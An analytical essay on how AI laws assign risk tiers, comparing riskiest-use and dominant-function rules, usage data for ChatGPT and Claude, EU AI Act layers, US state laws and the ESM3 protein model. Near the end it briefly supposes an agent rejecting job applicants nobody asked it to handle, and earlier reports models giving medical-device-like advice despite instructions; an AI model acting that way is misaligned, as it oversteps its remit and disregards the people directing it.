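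| An exclusion of hiring and all other Annex III uses in every document, with no examples that suggest them | Not high-risk |
| A description of the product as a writing tool only, with matching limits in every document | Not high-risk |

In the third row, the assistant might still handle 100,000 job-application requests a day. The provider has changed its documents, and perhaps nothing else.

The riskiest-use rule given earlier was T = max t(i) over all functions. The draft takes the maximum only over functions that the provider has not effectively excluded. With the invented tiers, excluding hiring alone would leave the assistant in tier 3 because it also answers health questions. Under the AI Act, excluding hiring could be enough to avoid high-risk classification, provided that the assistant is not a medical device and the provider also excludes the other Annex III uses. Some of those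 uses are easy to overlook. For example, a teacher's request to grade an exam or a lender's request to assess a borrower would fall under "general questions" in the invented table.

### The high water mark in US federal security

US federal agencies have applied a similar rule to their computer systems since 2004. Under Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199, an agency looks at each type of information on a system and rates the harm that would follow from losing its confidentiality, its integrity or its availability. The ratings are low, moderate or high. For the whole system, the agency takes the highest rating in each column, known as the high water mark. One example in the standard is a system that an agency uses for large purchases:

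| | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive contract information | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Routine administrative information | Low | Low | Low |
| Whole system | Moderate | Moderate | Low |

FIPS 200, from 2006, then assigns the system the highest of its three ratings. This system is moderate-impact, so the agency starts from the moderate set of security controls, even for its routine administrative files.

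This makes sense because the files share the same machines. Someone who breaks in through a poorly protected folder of staff schedules may be able to reach the contracts as well, so protecting the schedules also protects the contracts.

Later rules relax the high water mark. Guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which issues the standards, lets agencies adjust the controls. For example, a standby site that takes over during a failure only helps with availability. The purchasing system's availability rating is low, so the agency can drop the standby site if a risk assessment supports this. A separate instruction for national security systems, CNSSI 1253, does not combine the three ratings into one. An agency can also move its sensitive information to another system with its own protections and leave the rest in a lower category.

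The high water mark works best for dangers that all parts of a system share. Stealing an AI assistant's conversation logs or tampering with its model could affect health questions, job applications and birthday messages alike, so it makes sense to set the level of security by the most sensitive function. But testing whether the assistant ranks men above equally qualified women doesn't improve the birthday messages. Separating functions is also harder for an AI provider than for an agency, because a single model performs all of them. A provider could still move hiring to a separate product with its own checks, and make the general assistant refuse hiring tasks.

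### Rare uses and relabelling

The best argument for a riskiest-use rule is that a small share of use can do a lot of harm. Under this rule, millions of harmless requests don't lower the tier of a system that also sorts résumés, and regulators don't have to measure how often people use it for that. Splitting the harmless functions more finely doesn't lower the tier either, as the invented example showed.

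These advantages depend on the list of high-risk uses. Under Annex III, an assistant used to sort résumés is high-risk, but one that gives dangerous advice about mixing two medicines generally isn't. The Commission can add uses to the list, subject to conditions in the Act. Until it does, a system's tier depends on its riskiest listed use, even if people also use it for something riskier that isn't listed.

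### The cost to harmless uses

If the assistant is high-risk because it is used in hiring, its provider takes on the high-risk duties for the whole product, even though other uses make up 99% of the total. Estimates of the cost vary widely. The Commission estimated €23,850 to €40,400 for each of certain high-risk systems, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*. The industry group DIGITALEUROPE puts the initial cost at €320,000 to €600,000 for a company of about 50 people that makes an AI-based product, plus up to €150,000 a year, according to Digital Watch's *DIGITALEUROPE urges changes to EU AI Act rules for industry*. The industry figures are for products under Annex I, so they may be a poor guide to the cost for a chatbot.

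Even by the industry figures, the cost would be small for a provider with ten million requests a day. An annual cost of €150,000 is about 0.004 cents per request. A general-purpose system would presumably cost more to assess, because there is more to test, but even a hundredfold increase would keep the cost under half a cent per request. Small developers have a much stronger case for objecting to the cost.

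Some duties may be hard to meet however much a provider spends. The Act requires training data to be relevant and sufficiently representative, which DIHK points out is difficult with very large and changing datasets. A provider can check a few hundred thousand past hiring decisions against that standard, but it is much less clear what "representative" means for the data behind a model that also writes poems and fixes software.

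Since the Act's requirements vary with a system's intended purpose, a sensible authority would ask for discrimination tests on résumé ranking but not on birthday messages. US agencies adjust their controls in much the same way. But a provider then learns rather little from the high-risk label, because the main task is still to decide which duties apply to which function.

### One tier for almost everything

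Business groups fear that the draft EU guidelines will put general-purpose AI in the high-risk category (Borak, 2026, *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns*). BSA warns in its consultation response that paragraphs 11, 12 and 90 together "effectively eliminate" general-purpose systems as a category. If every broadly marketed assistant is classified as high-risk, the tier no longer separates the more dangerous assistants from the less dangerous.

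The opposite outcome, in which almost no general assistant is classified as high-risk, seems at least as likely. Large providers have lawyers who can write consistent exclusions, and they can remove a few recruitment examples from their websites. If they all do so, the tier will be just as uninformative, though it will cost providers much less.

Narrow products could fare better under the draft. ACT represents small developers, many of whom build on other companies' models. Its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026) doesn't reject paragraph 12, but asks the Commission to confirm that a clearly limited product is not high-risk merely because its underlying model could do more. The draft already seems to imply this, and it would be strange if a spelling checker became high-risk because its model could also rank job applicants.

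### Exclusions on paper

BSA would make exclusions easier. It argues that a general-purpose system should not be high-risk if its provider clearly presents it as not specifically designed for high-risk uses, and that a customer who uses it for hiring should take on the provider's duties. That may work for a large software company with compliance staff, but it is much less realistic for the manager of a small shop who pastes twelve résumés into a chatbot and has never heard of Annex III. Almost any chatbot could also meet BSA's standard, because its makers did not design it specifically for hiring.

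The draft is stricter than that, but it has a weakness that the Council's 2022 text did not. Paragraph 12 requires a provider to be consistent about what its system is for, but not to find out whether people ignore the exclusion or to act if they do. The Council's text would have required a provider that learned of misuse to respond in proportion to how widespread and serious it was. It would also have rejected an exclusion if the provider had good reason to think people would ignore it.

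A workable rule could combine the two by requiring the provider to exclude hiring in all its materials, have the assistant decline to rank applicants, and periodically test whether it does. The medical experiments by Weissman and colleagues support such testing, since the models gave device-like advice despite instructions not to. Regulators would have to tolerate some failures, because no assistant will decline every time. But if the assistant ranks applicants in most of these tests, the exclusion should not count.

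## Should the whole system be regulated according to its dominant function?

It makes sense to assign a product with one clear purpose, such as a programming tool, to the regulator that knows that purpose best. A general assistant is much harder to assign. Its main function can change within months and depends on who measures it, and most of the harm may come from functions that few people use.

### Translating primary mode of action

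For an AI system, the nearest equivalent of a primary mode of action is the function that contributes most to the benefit its provider intends. Experts can compare the contributions of a stent's scaffold and its drug because both help keep the same artery open, but an assistant's coding help and health answers have no shared goal by which to compare them. The assistant is more like the FDA's hypothetical glaucoma contact lens, for which the agency could not name a primary mode of action.

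Applying the rule to assistants requires another measure of dominance. Share of use is the obvious one because providers already have the logs, but it gives a request for a birthday message the same weight as a question about chest pain.

Revenue reflects what customers will pay for, but a subscription usually covers every function at once. Where a provider can trace revenue to each function, ranking functions by revenue may give a different result from counting requests. *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) reports that about three-quarters of requests on ChatGPT's Free plan in September 2026 were unrelated to work, compared with 57.6% on the low-cost Go plan. Counting only subscribers would therefore give work more weight, although OpenAI also earns advertising revenue from both plans.

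Some customers pay by the token, a short piece of text that the model reads or writes. Anthropic (2026) found in its June Economic Index report that work conversations about building apps used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation used about a fifth as many. Measured by tokens, one conversation about building an app therefore counts as much as about 15 explanations.

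Regulators can easily check how a company markets a system, but the company can easily change that marketing. Companies also tend to advertise whatever is new. For example, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) advertises a "dedicated experience" for health and wellness inside a product that people mostly use for other things.

Design purpose is closest to the FDA's approach and harder to fake, because design decisions leave evidence. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), US users can now connect their medical records and Apple Health data, a feature that had to be built deliberately. But this only shows that health is one of ChatGPT's purposes, and a product designed to help with anything may not have a main purpose.

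With a few added assumptions, the invented assistant gets a different result under each measure:

| Measure | Assumption | Main function | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of use | Drafting is 50% of requests | Drafting | 1 |
| Revenue | A coding request earns four times as much as any other | Coding | 2 |
| Marketing | The current campaign is about health | Health questions | 3 |
| Design purpose | The provider built "an assistant for any task" | None | No result |

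### What people use ChatGPT and Claude for

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released data on 1 million ChatGPT messages a month, from July 2024 to September 2026. All came from adults with personal accounts. A language model gave each message one of 23 labels, which OpenAI then grouped into seven topics. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, gives the shares for four of them:

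| Topic | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Technical help (programming, math and data analysis) | 13.5% | 4.6% |

Looking up information accounts for about a fifth of ChatGPT use, roughly the same share as writing (Southern, *ChatGPT Data*, 2026). OpenAI acknowledges in *Signals individual data* (2026) that the data leave out business accounts and its coding agent, Codex, so they probably understate business and technical use.

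Practical guidance comes first partly because the topic is so broad. In the data dictionary for an earlier release, OpenAI lists four labels under it: how-to advice, tutoring, brainstorming, and health, fitness, beauty and self-care. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 study by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, used the same grouping and found that practical guidance made up 28.3% of messages and writing 28.1%. Tutoring alone was 10.2%, so if it had been a separate topic, practical guidance would have dropped to 18.1% and writing would have led by ten points.

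Other researchers sort by subject instead of by the kind of help people want. For Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, researchers collected 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from an opt-in panel of Americans between July 2025 and June 2026, and sorted them into 28 subjects. Rijo (2026), in *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions*, reports a third approach, in which OpenAI matched US work requests to job activities from a government database. Each approach puts a different function first:

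| How requests are sorted | Largest category | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven broad topics | Practical guidance | 28.1% | Rijo |
| 28 subjects, US panel | Health and medicine | About 10% | Rutgers University |
| Job activities, US work requests only | Making decisions | 21.6% | Rijo |

These results are compatible because one request can fit several categories. A nurse who asks which dressing to order for a wound is seeking practical guidance about health to make a decision. But a dominant-function rule requires a single category, so whoever writes the list of categories has a large say in who regulates the product.

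The figures for Anthropic's Claude also depend on how conversations are categorized. The Decoder reports that coding was the top use, at 35%, in a sample of one million conversations from February 2026 that included both the Claude.ai chatbot and direct access by developers. Anthropic's June report instead sorted conversations by what Claude produced, using more than 30 categories. Explanations came first at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. All code and technical work made up about a sixth.

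The two Claude samples cover different products, so the gap doesn't show that coding fell by half. The June breakdown covers chat and Cowork, which handles longer tasks, but not the programming tool Claude Code. So whether coding is Claude's main function depends partly on whether a regulator treats Claude Code as part of the same system.

### Health and companionship

OpenAI estimated in January 2026 that more than 5% of ChatGPT messages worldwide were about health care, according to Medical Economics' *40 million people now use ChatGPT daily for health questions* (2026). The Rutgers figure is about twice as high, but the two are hard to compare because Rutgers counted conversations instead of messages and used only those that Americans volunteered to share.

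Some of this use is serious. Yam (2026) reports in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* that people use chatbots to diagnose themselves and to learn more about lab results. Health still would not rank first among OpenAI's seven topics, because it has no topic of its own.

Companionship is rarer and harder to measure. In the 2025 ChatGPT study, relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages, which OpenAI's researchers called "fairly small", according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched*. That was still nearly 50 million messages a day. The category only roughly matches companionship, since it would probably include a question about how to apologize to a sister, while a long romantic role-play might be counted under games. Anthropic's June report gives no overall share for health or companionship, but it reports that medical questions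 and requests for emotional support become more common on weekends.

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, to provide information about chatbots that act as companions, without waiting for companionship to become a main function.

### How much harm comes from the main function?

To estimate a system's expected harm, a regulator could multiply each function's share of use, s(i), by h(i), the expected harm per million uses of that function, and add up the results:

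H = Σ s(i) × h(i)

The harm figures below are invented, like the assistant itself, and the units are arbitrary.

| Function | Share of use | Harm per million uses | Contribution to H | Share of total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 50% | 0.1 | 0.05 | 3% |
| General questions | 30% | 0.2 | 0.06 | 3% |
| Coding | 14% | 1 | 0.14 | 8% |
| Health questions | 5% | 20 | 1.00 | 57% |
| Sorting job applications | 1% | 50 | 0.50 | 29% |
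| Whole assistant | 100% | | 1.75 | 100% |

Drafting is half of all use but causes about 3% of the harm. Health questions and job sorting together are 6% of use but cause about 86% of the harm. The dominant-function rule would set the assistant's tier by the function that causes the least harm.

This conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. If the estimates for health and job sorting were ten times too high, those two functions would still cause 38% of the harm, three times as much as drafting.

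A very small chance of catastrophe has a much larger effect. Suppose each coding request also had a one-in-a-trillion chance of enabling a cyberattack that did 100 million units of harm. That would add 100 units per million coding requests and raise H from 1.75 to 15.75. Coding would then account for 90% of the expected harm, and health and job sorting for less than 10%.

If the chance of such an attack were one in a trillion per coding request, a system handling ten million requests a day, 1.4 million of them for coding, would produce one about every 2,000 years. A regulator could not tell from incident logs whether the true chance was one in a trillion or one in ten trillion, but coding's share of the expected harm would be 90% in the first case and 49% in the second. Expected harm is a better guide than popularity when a function's failures are frequent enough to count. For very rare disasters,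 a regulator would be ranking functions mostly by guesswork.

### The case for the rule

The best reason to regulate a system according to its dominant function is that it puts one regulator in charge. If separate agencies for health, employment and data protection each supervised part of an assistant, each might assume that another was handling a fault in the shared model. A single lead regulator would be responsible for that fault, and the provider would know whom to contact.

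Regulating a system by its dominant function also takes little work and is fairly predictable when the product has a real main purpose. The provider classifies one function instead of forty, and nobody has to search private conversations for rare uses. Treating a coding tool as a medical device because a programmer asks it about a rash would achieve little, and a regulator with software expertise will probably do more for the tool's safety than one with medical expertise.

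The FDA's experience supports the rule only as a way to choose a lead regulator, since the agency sets risk tiers separately.

Even for choosing a regulator, the dominant-function rule has a problem with general assistants. Health, hiring and lending have specialized regulators, but writing, looking things up and everyday advice mostly don't. An assistant's most popular functions may therefore fall under no sector regulator, even though several regulators cover its less popular ones.

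This may be why it is hard to find proposals to assign each AI product to a lead sector regulator by its main function. The UK government's 2023 white paper on AI regulation came fairly close. It left AI to existing regulators, each applying shared principles within its own field, with some central coordination. But it had no equivalent of the FDA's test for deciding which regulator should lead on a product that crossed several fields. The EU's AI Office supervises many general-purpose systems, but whether it supervises a given system depends mainly on who made the model, not on the system's main function.

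### The primary function test for encryption

US export controls have used a primary-function test for encryption since 2010. Controlling every product that encrypts data would have covered printers, games and household appliances. The government therefore exempted any product whose primary function wasn't information security, computing, communications or networking, as long as its encryption only supported that primary function.

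A 2016 revision moved the test into the main control entry, 5A002. With various exceptions, the entry now covers strong encryption in products whose primary function is information security, in digital communication and networking equipment, and in computers and other products whose primary function is storing or processing information. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the controls, describes an item's primary function as its obvious or main purpose, not one that supports another function.

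This is a test of design purpose, and it works well for a washing machine, because the encrypted connection to the owner's phone exists to help with the laundry. An assistant's functions don't support one another in this way. For example, it can answer questions about medicines and write birthday messages, but neither function exists to help with the other.

The entry also covers some products whose primary function would otherwise exclude them. It covers such a product if the encryption supports a secondary function and comes from a built-in component that would be controlled if sold separately. So a hospital scanner with a secure video-call unit could still need checking, even though its main purpose is to scan patients.

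An AI law could copy this backstop by giving a system the tier of its main function unless another of its functions would be in a stricter tier by itself. But the invented assistant would then return to tier 3 because of its health answers, as it would under the riskiest-use rule. The export test only decides whether one kind of control applies, and many controlled encryption products can still be exported without an individual license. A law that used the same test to set every duty on an assistant would rely on it far more.

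### When the main function changes

In July 2024, a regulator that classified ChatGPT by its largest topic would have called it a writing tool. Practical guidance has been the largest topic every month since March 2025, so the classification would have been out of date within eight months.

New tools can speed up such changes. OpenAI released an image tool, ChatGPT Images 2.0, in April 2026. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the share of messages about images and other media then rose to 7.8%, and to 8.8% by September. That share had been 2% two years earlier, though it is still far below that of the largest category.

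How people use a system can also change without an update. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people doubled the number of distinct tasks they had tried within six months of signing up. A chatbot's main function may change when programmers move to a separate coding tool that the chatbot's regulator isn't looking at.

Even a revision to the statistics could change who regulates a chatbot. The 2025 study put non-work messages above 70% by June 2025. OpenAI later enlarged its sample and restated the earlier months, and Rijo notes that in the new series the share was still only 67.8% in September 2026. A difference of a few points could change which function is dominant if the two largest were as close as writing and practical guidance were in 2025.

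Suppose an update makes the invented assistant much better at coding. Coding rises from 14% to 40% of use, drafting falls to 30% and general questions to 24%, while health answers and ranking job applicants stay at 5% and 1%. Coding is now the dominant function, so the whole assistant moves from tier 1 to tier 2, although these last two functions are as risky as before. A provider could also keep a risky function's share of use low by offering a popular harmless one, such as cartoon portraits, for free.

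A regulator could make products change category less often by reassigning them only after a new function had been dominant for a full year. ChatGPT would then have changed category once, in March 2026. The FDA is even stricter about reassigning combination products, but unlike ChatGPT, a stent doesn't gain new functions once it is in use.

Waiting a year would make the rule more stable, but it still wouldn't cover the changes that matter most for safety. When OpenAI let people connect their medical records to ChatGPT, wrong answers became more serious whether or not health was its main function. A provider should have to report a change like that when it happens, regardless of what share of use it accounts for.

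## How do AI laws combine duties on models with duties on uses?

Regulators can avoid classifying a whole assistant by a single function. They can put some duties on the model, because every product built on it inherits its faults, and others on uses that could harm particular people. The EU's AI Act includes both kinds of duty. The best-known US state laws each cover one or the other, and South Korea has a lighter version of both.

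### Four layers in the EU

| Layer | Who owes the duties | Main duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every general-purpose model | The model's developer | Technical documents, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, a public summary of training content | August 2, 2025 |
| Models with systemic risk | The model's developer | Evaluations, including deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave; reducing systemic risks; incident reports; cybersecurity | August 2, 2025 |
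| Transparency | Providers and users of certain systems | Telling people that they are dealing with AI, marking synthetic content | August 2, 2026 (December 2, 2026 for marking by older systems) |
| High-risk systems | The system's provider, with lighter duties for organizations that use it | Risk management, data quality, documentation, logs, human oversight, accuracy | December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring |

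The first layer depends on what counts as a general-purpose model. The Act requires "significant generality" but doesn't define it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* summarizes the rule of thumb in the Commission's guidelines, under which a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. An operation is a single addition or multiplication. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of data, so training a model with 10 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^23 operations.

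The developer of such a model has the four duties in the first row, which come from the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 53*. If it releases the model under a free and open-source license and publishes the parameters, it doesn't have to prepare the technical documents or the information for other companies, unless the model has systemic risk.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk when its training takes more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission says the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, which cost tens of millions of euros to train. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

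According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the risks these developers must address include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Training compute is a crude guide to these risks because it measures the computation used to train a model, whereas developers' own capability thresholds are based on what the model can do. But a developer can calculate compute before training ends, when there is no finished model to test.

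The Act's rules for high-risk systems are its most detailed and least complete. The Act presumes that a system complies if it meets official European standards, but the European Parliament reports that only one of these, on quality management, was ready by October 2026. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. It points developers to a voluntary code of practice, but following the code doesn't create the same presumption of compliance.

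For another year, the EU will have binding rules for the models behind hiring tools, but its duties for high-risk systems won't apply to the tools themselves. Data protection and discrimination law still apply to the tools.

### From a model to a hiring tool

Suppose a developer trains a model with 250 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes about 3 × 10^25 operations. A software vendor uses the model to build a tool that ranks job applicants, and an employer buys the tool. Suppose also that the high-risk rules are in force.

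The developer owes both sets of model duties whether or not it is based in the EU, because the scope provision reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market. The developer has to test the model for large-scale dangers such as help with cyberattacks, but it doesn't have to test whether the vendor's tool ranks women fairly.

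Ranking applicants is a high-risk use and the vendor is the provider of the system, so the vendor must manage the tool's risks, check its data, keep technical documents, design the tool so that a person can oversee it, and register it in an EU database. The vendor mostly checks its own compliance. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessment bodies. If the tool also chats with applicants, the vendor must make sure they know they are talking to a machine.

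The employer is a "deployer", the Act's term for an organization that uses a system professionally. It must follow the vendor's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using the tool. A rejected applicant can ask the employer to explain the tool's role in the decision.

The vendor will probably adjust the model with its own hiring data. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that a company can become the provider of a new general-purpose model if its changes use at least a third as much compute as the original training. Here that threshold would be 10^25 operations, so a vendor that used 10^21 would reach only one ten-thousandth of it.

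This compute test keeps small companies out of the model rules, but it can miss important changes. A short round of further training can weaken a model's refusals with very little compute. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose also assessing whether the change creates or increases a risk. That would be harder to apply, but a vendor that removed a model's safety training could no longer rely on its low compute use to avoid the model rules.

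### What happens when the purpose changes

Article 25 of the Act moves the provider's duties from one company to another. According to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of these things:

- It puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system that stays high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of another system, such as a general chatbot, so that the system becomes high-risk.

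Suppose the employer cancels the vendor's tool and sets up the developer's general chatbot to rank applicants. The developer ruled out hiring in the chatbot's documents, so the chatbot was not high-risk when it was sold. By giving it a new purpose, the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the duties the vendor had, including technical documentation and risk management.

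The original provider normally has to help its successor. The 2026 amendment defined this help as enough documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failures, and targeted access for testing. But the original provider does not have to help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

An exclusion therefore benefits the developer in two ways: it can keep the chatbot out of the high-risk tier under paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft guidelines, and it removes the developer's duty under Article 25 to help a customer who ignores the exclusion. That customer then has the most duties despite having the least information. An employer that knows this might buy a tool designed for hiring instead, which is presumably the intended result.

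Two other articles might help. Article 53 entitles companies that want to build a model into their own systems to information about the model, but it isn't clear that an employer using a finished chatbot counts as one. Article 25 requires suppliers of models, tools and components for a high-risk system to agree in writing on what help they will give. Its exemption for free and open-source tools doesn't cover general-purpose models. A small employer would probably struggle to negotiate such an agreement with OpenAI.

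### The AI Office and national authorities

Different authorities may supervise the model and the product. In the European Union, the AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final text of the 2026 amendment, also gives it sole authority over systems from the same company or group as their model, and over systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine.

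Hiring is not among the exceptions, so the result depends on who built the tool:

| Arrangement | Supervisor of the model's developer | Supervisor of the system's provider | Supervisor of the employer or operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vendor builds a hiring tool on another company's model | AI Office | National authority | National authority |
| The developer sells its own hiring tool | AI Office | AI Office | National authority |
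| The developer sells its own system for managing a power grid | AI Office | National authority | National authority |

The power grid is different because critical infrastructure is one of the exceptions. The exception for police forces covers only systems that they provide themselves, so it doesn't apply to a force that just uses a company's chatbot. National authorities supervise the force as a deployer, and the AI Office still supervises the company.

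The amendment's stated reason for this division is coherence, since the AI Office already oversees the models. The division makes sense when a fault could lie in either the model or the chatbot built on it, because one authority can investigate both. But two identical hiring tools can have different supervisors just because one vendor trained its own model. The AI Office would then need to know as much about hiring as the national authority that oversees the competing tool.

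A national authority that suspects a problem with a system that the AI Office supervises can't open its own case under the Act. It can send the office a reasoned request, but the office has up to four months to say whether it will act, and the developer's hiring tool could process many applications in that time.

### Laws based on size and laws based on use

Some laws place duties only on models or only on uses, while EU law does both. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a safety framework. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

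New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that New York's law also applies to developers with revenue above $500 million and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

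Colorado's AI Act of 2024 took the opposite approach, with no size threshold. It covered systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, "consequential decisions" about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. The original text generally exempted chatbots with a suitable usage policy, unless someone deployed one as a substantial factor in such a decision. This tied duties to actual use more closely than EU law does. The legislature postponed the law in 2025 before it applied, so it is more useful as a drafting example than as evidence of how a use-based law works in practice.

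South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, imposes duties on both models and uses. It can require companies to assess and reduce the risks of systems trained with at least 10^26 operations. It also sets separate duties, such as human oversight, for "high-impact" uses, including hiring and loan screening. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is small even for a modest company.

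| Law | Trigger | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Model above 10^26 operations; most duties require revenue above $500 million | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developer | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developer | Similar duties, plus annual outside audits from 2028 |
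| Colorado AI Act (2024 text) | Use in a consequential decision | Reasonable care against discrimination, impact assessments |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 operations, or a high-impact use | Risk management for the first; oversight and explanations for the second |

The hypothetical developer's model, trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, counts as having systemic risk in the EU but is too small for SB 53 to cover. Colorado's original text would cover the vendor's hiring tool whatever the size of its model. SB 53 has no duties specific to hiring, so even if the model were ten times larger, SB 53 wouldn't require anyone to test the tool's rankings for discrimination.

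Size-based laws suit dangers that come from the model itself and could appear in any product, such as help with a cyberattack. They also limit the duties to a handful of companies that can afford to comply. Use-based laws suit harms that depend on the setting, such as an applicant being unfairly rejected, which a small model can cause as easily as a large one. A state with only one kind of law must therefore rely on its other laws to address the remaining harms.

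### ESM3, a narrow model with serious hazards

Layered duties fail if a dangerous model falls under none of them. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the EU's model rules apply to ESM3, a biological model that works with proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and ESM3 fills in the rest, which lets researchers design new proteins and test thousands of variants on a computer.

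The researchers first divided a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They judged that ESM3 could make four of the steps easier: designing the agent, building it, learning from tests, and turning it into a weapon. They based these subjective ratings on the model's documentation and acknowledge that they did not measure the effect. Others they cite think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much real-world risk, since an attacker still needs materials, a laboratory and skill.

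Even if the danger is real, the Act probably doesn't cover it. Under the Act, only general-purpose models can be classed as having systemic risk, and the Commission's guidelines say a general-purpose model normally generates language, whereas ESM3 generates proteins. The guidelines also give models of physical systems as an example of models that aren't general-purpose. The Act itself is less clear, because it doesn't specify whether a model can be general within a single field such as protein biology.

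The Act lists biological sequences among the kinds of input and output that the Commission may consider when it decides whether a model has systemic risk, but a model like ESM3 probably doesn't reach that stage.

Training compute doesn't put ESM3 in the systemic-risk layer either. Qureshi and colleagues give 1.07 × 10^24 operations for its smallest version, but that figure seems to belong to the largest, which has 98 billion parameters. The usual estimate for the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on 771 billion tokens, is only about 6.5 × 10^21. If that estimate is right, the smallest version, which anyone can download, is below even the 10^23 guideline. The larger versions are available only through the developer's service, which filters for safety.

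The other layers of regulation don't cover ESM3. Protein design is not on the EU's list of high-risk uses, and even the largest ESM3 model used about a hundredth of the training compute needed to reach the thresholds in California and South Korea.

Qureshi and colleagues suggest four remedies. The Commission could read "generality" more broadly and designate ESM3 under the existing Act, or it could revise its guidelines. Lawmakers could amend the Act to let the Commission designate dangerous models whether or not they are general-purpose, or they could add biological models to export controls. Qureshi and colleagues consider designation under the existing Act the easiest short-term step. An amendment would take longer, but it would fix the actual problem, which is that a model must be able to do many things before the Act's rules on potential for harm apply to it.

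Designation would still have limited effect on the small version, because people who have already downloaded it can keep their copies. It could matter more for the next model, if the developer had to assess the risk before deciding whether to publish the weights.

### Duplicate tests and missing information

One objection to layering is that it makes several companies do similar paperwork. The developer tests the model, the vendor tests the tool, and a product covered by its own safety law may need a further assessment. The 2026 amendment removes some of this duplication. A high-risk system that meets the EU's cybersecurity law can count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The Commission can also limit AI Act requirements for some regulated products if their own laws already provide equal protection.

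Much of the remaining work differs between the developer and the company that adapts its model. Hacker and Holweg argue that the developer should test the base model on standard benchmarks and the adapting company should test the result in the setting where people will use it. For example, the developer can't know how a hiring-software vendor will present résumés to the model, and the vendor can't afford to test whether a frontier model would help someone make nerve agents.

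In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2026) bases a similar division on principles including control, foreseeability and benefit. Under them, the developer should be responsible for the training data because it alone chose that data, and the employer should be responsible for ignoring the tool's warnings.

A more serious objection is that responsibility can fall between companies, because a bad result can have several causes. Hacker and Holweg recommend keeping the base model so that someone can compare it with the modified version. If the vendor's tool ranks women lower and the base model doesn't, the vendor's changes are the likely cause. But suppose the base model ranks women two points lower on average and the finished tool ranks them six points lower. The developer can say that two points was too small to matter, and the vendor can say that it didn't create the bias.

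The comparison also requires information that the vendor may not have. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 12* reproduces the Act's minimum list of what a developer must tell companies that build on its model. The list includes the model's intended tasks, its usage policies, technical details, and information about the training data. It doesn't include the developer's evaluation results, which are in the documents that regulators can request.

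Article 53 does require the information to give these companies "a good understanding" of the model's capabilities and limitations. A vendor could argue that this is impossible without some test results, but the developer can withhold trade secrets. A better rule would require a developer to share any results that bear on a high-risk use it permits. A developer that permits use in hiring would then have to disclose the two-point gap, but could keep its cyberattack test results confidential.

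### Agents with uses nobody listed

Layering also assumes that someone can identify a system's uses before the duties apply. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that a system can move to another tier when someone repurposes it, and that the purpose of general-purpose and agentic systems can be especially hard to determine. An agent asked to "sort out the staffing problem" might read applications, reject some and reply to the applicants, although nobody bought it as a hiring tool.

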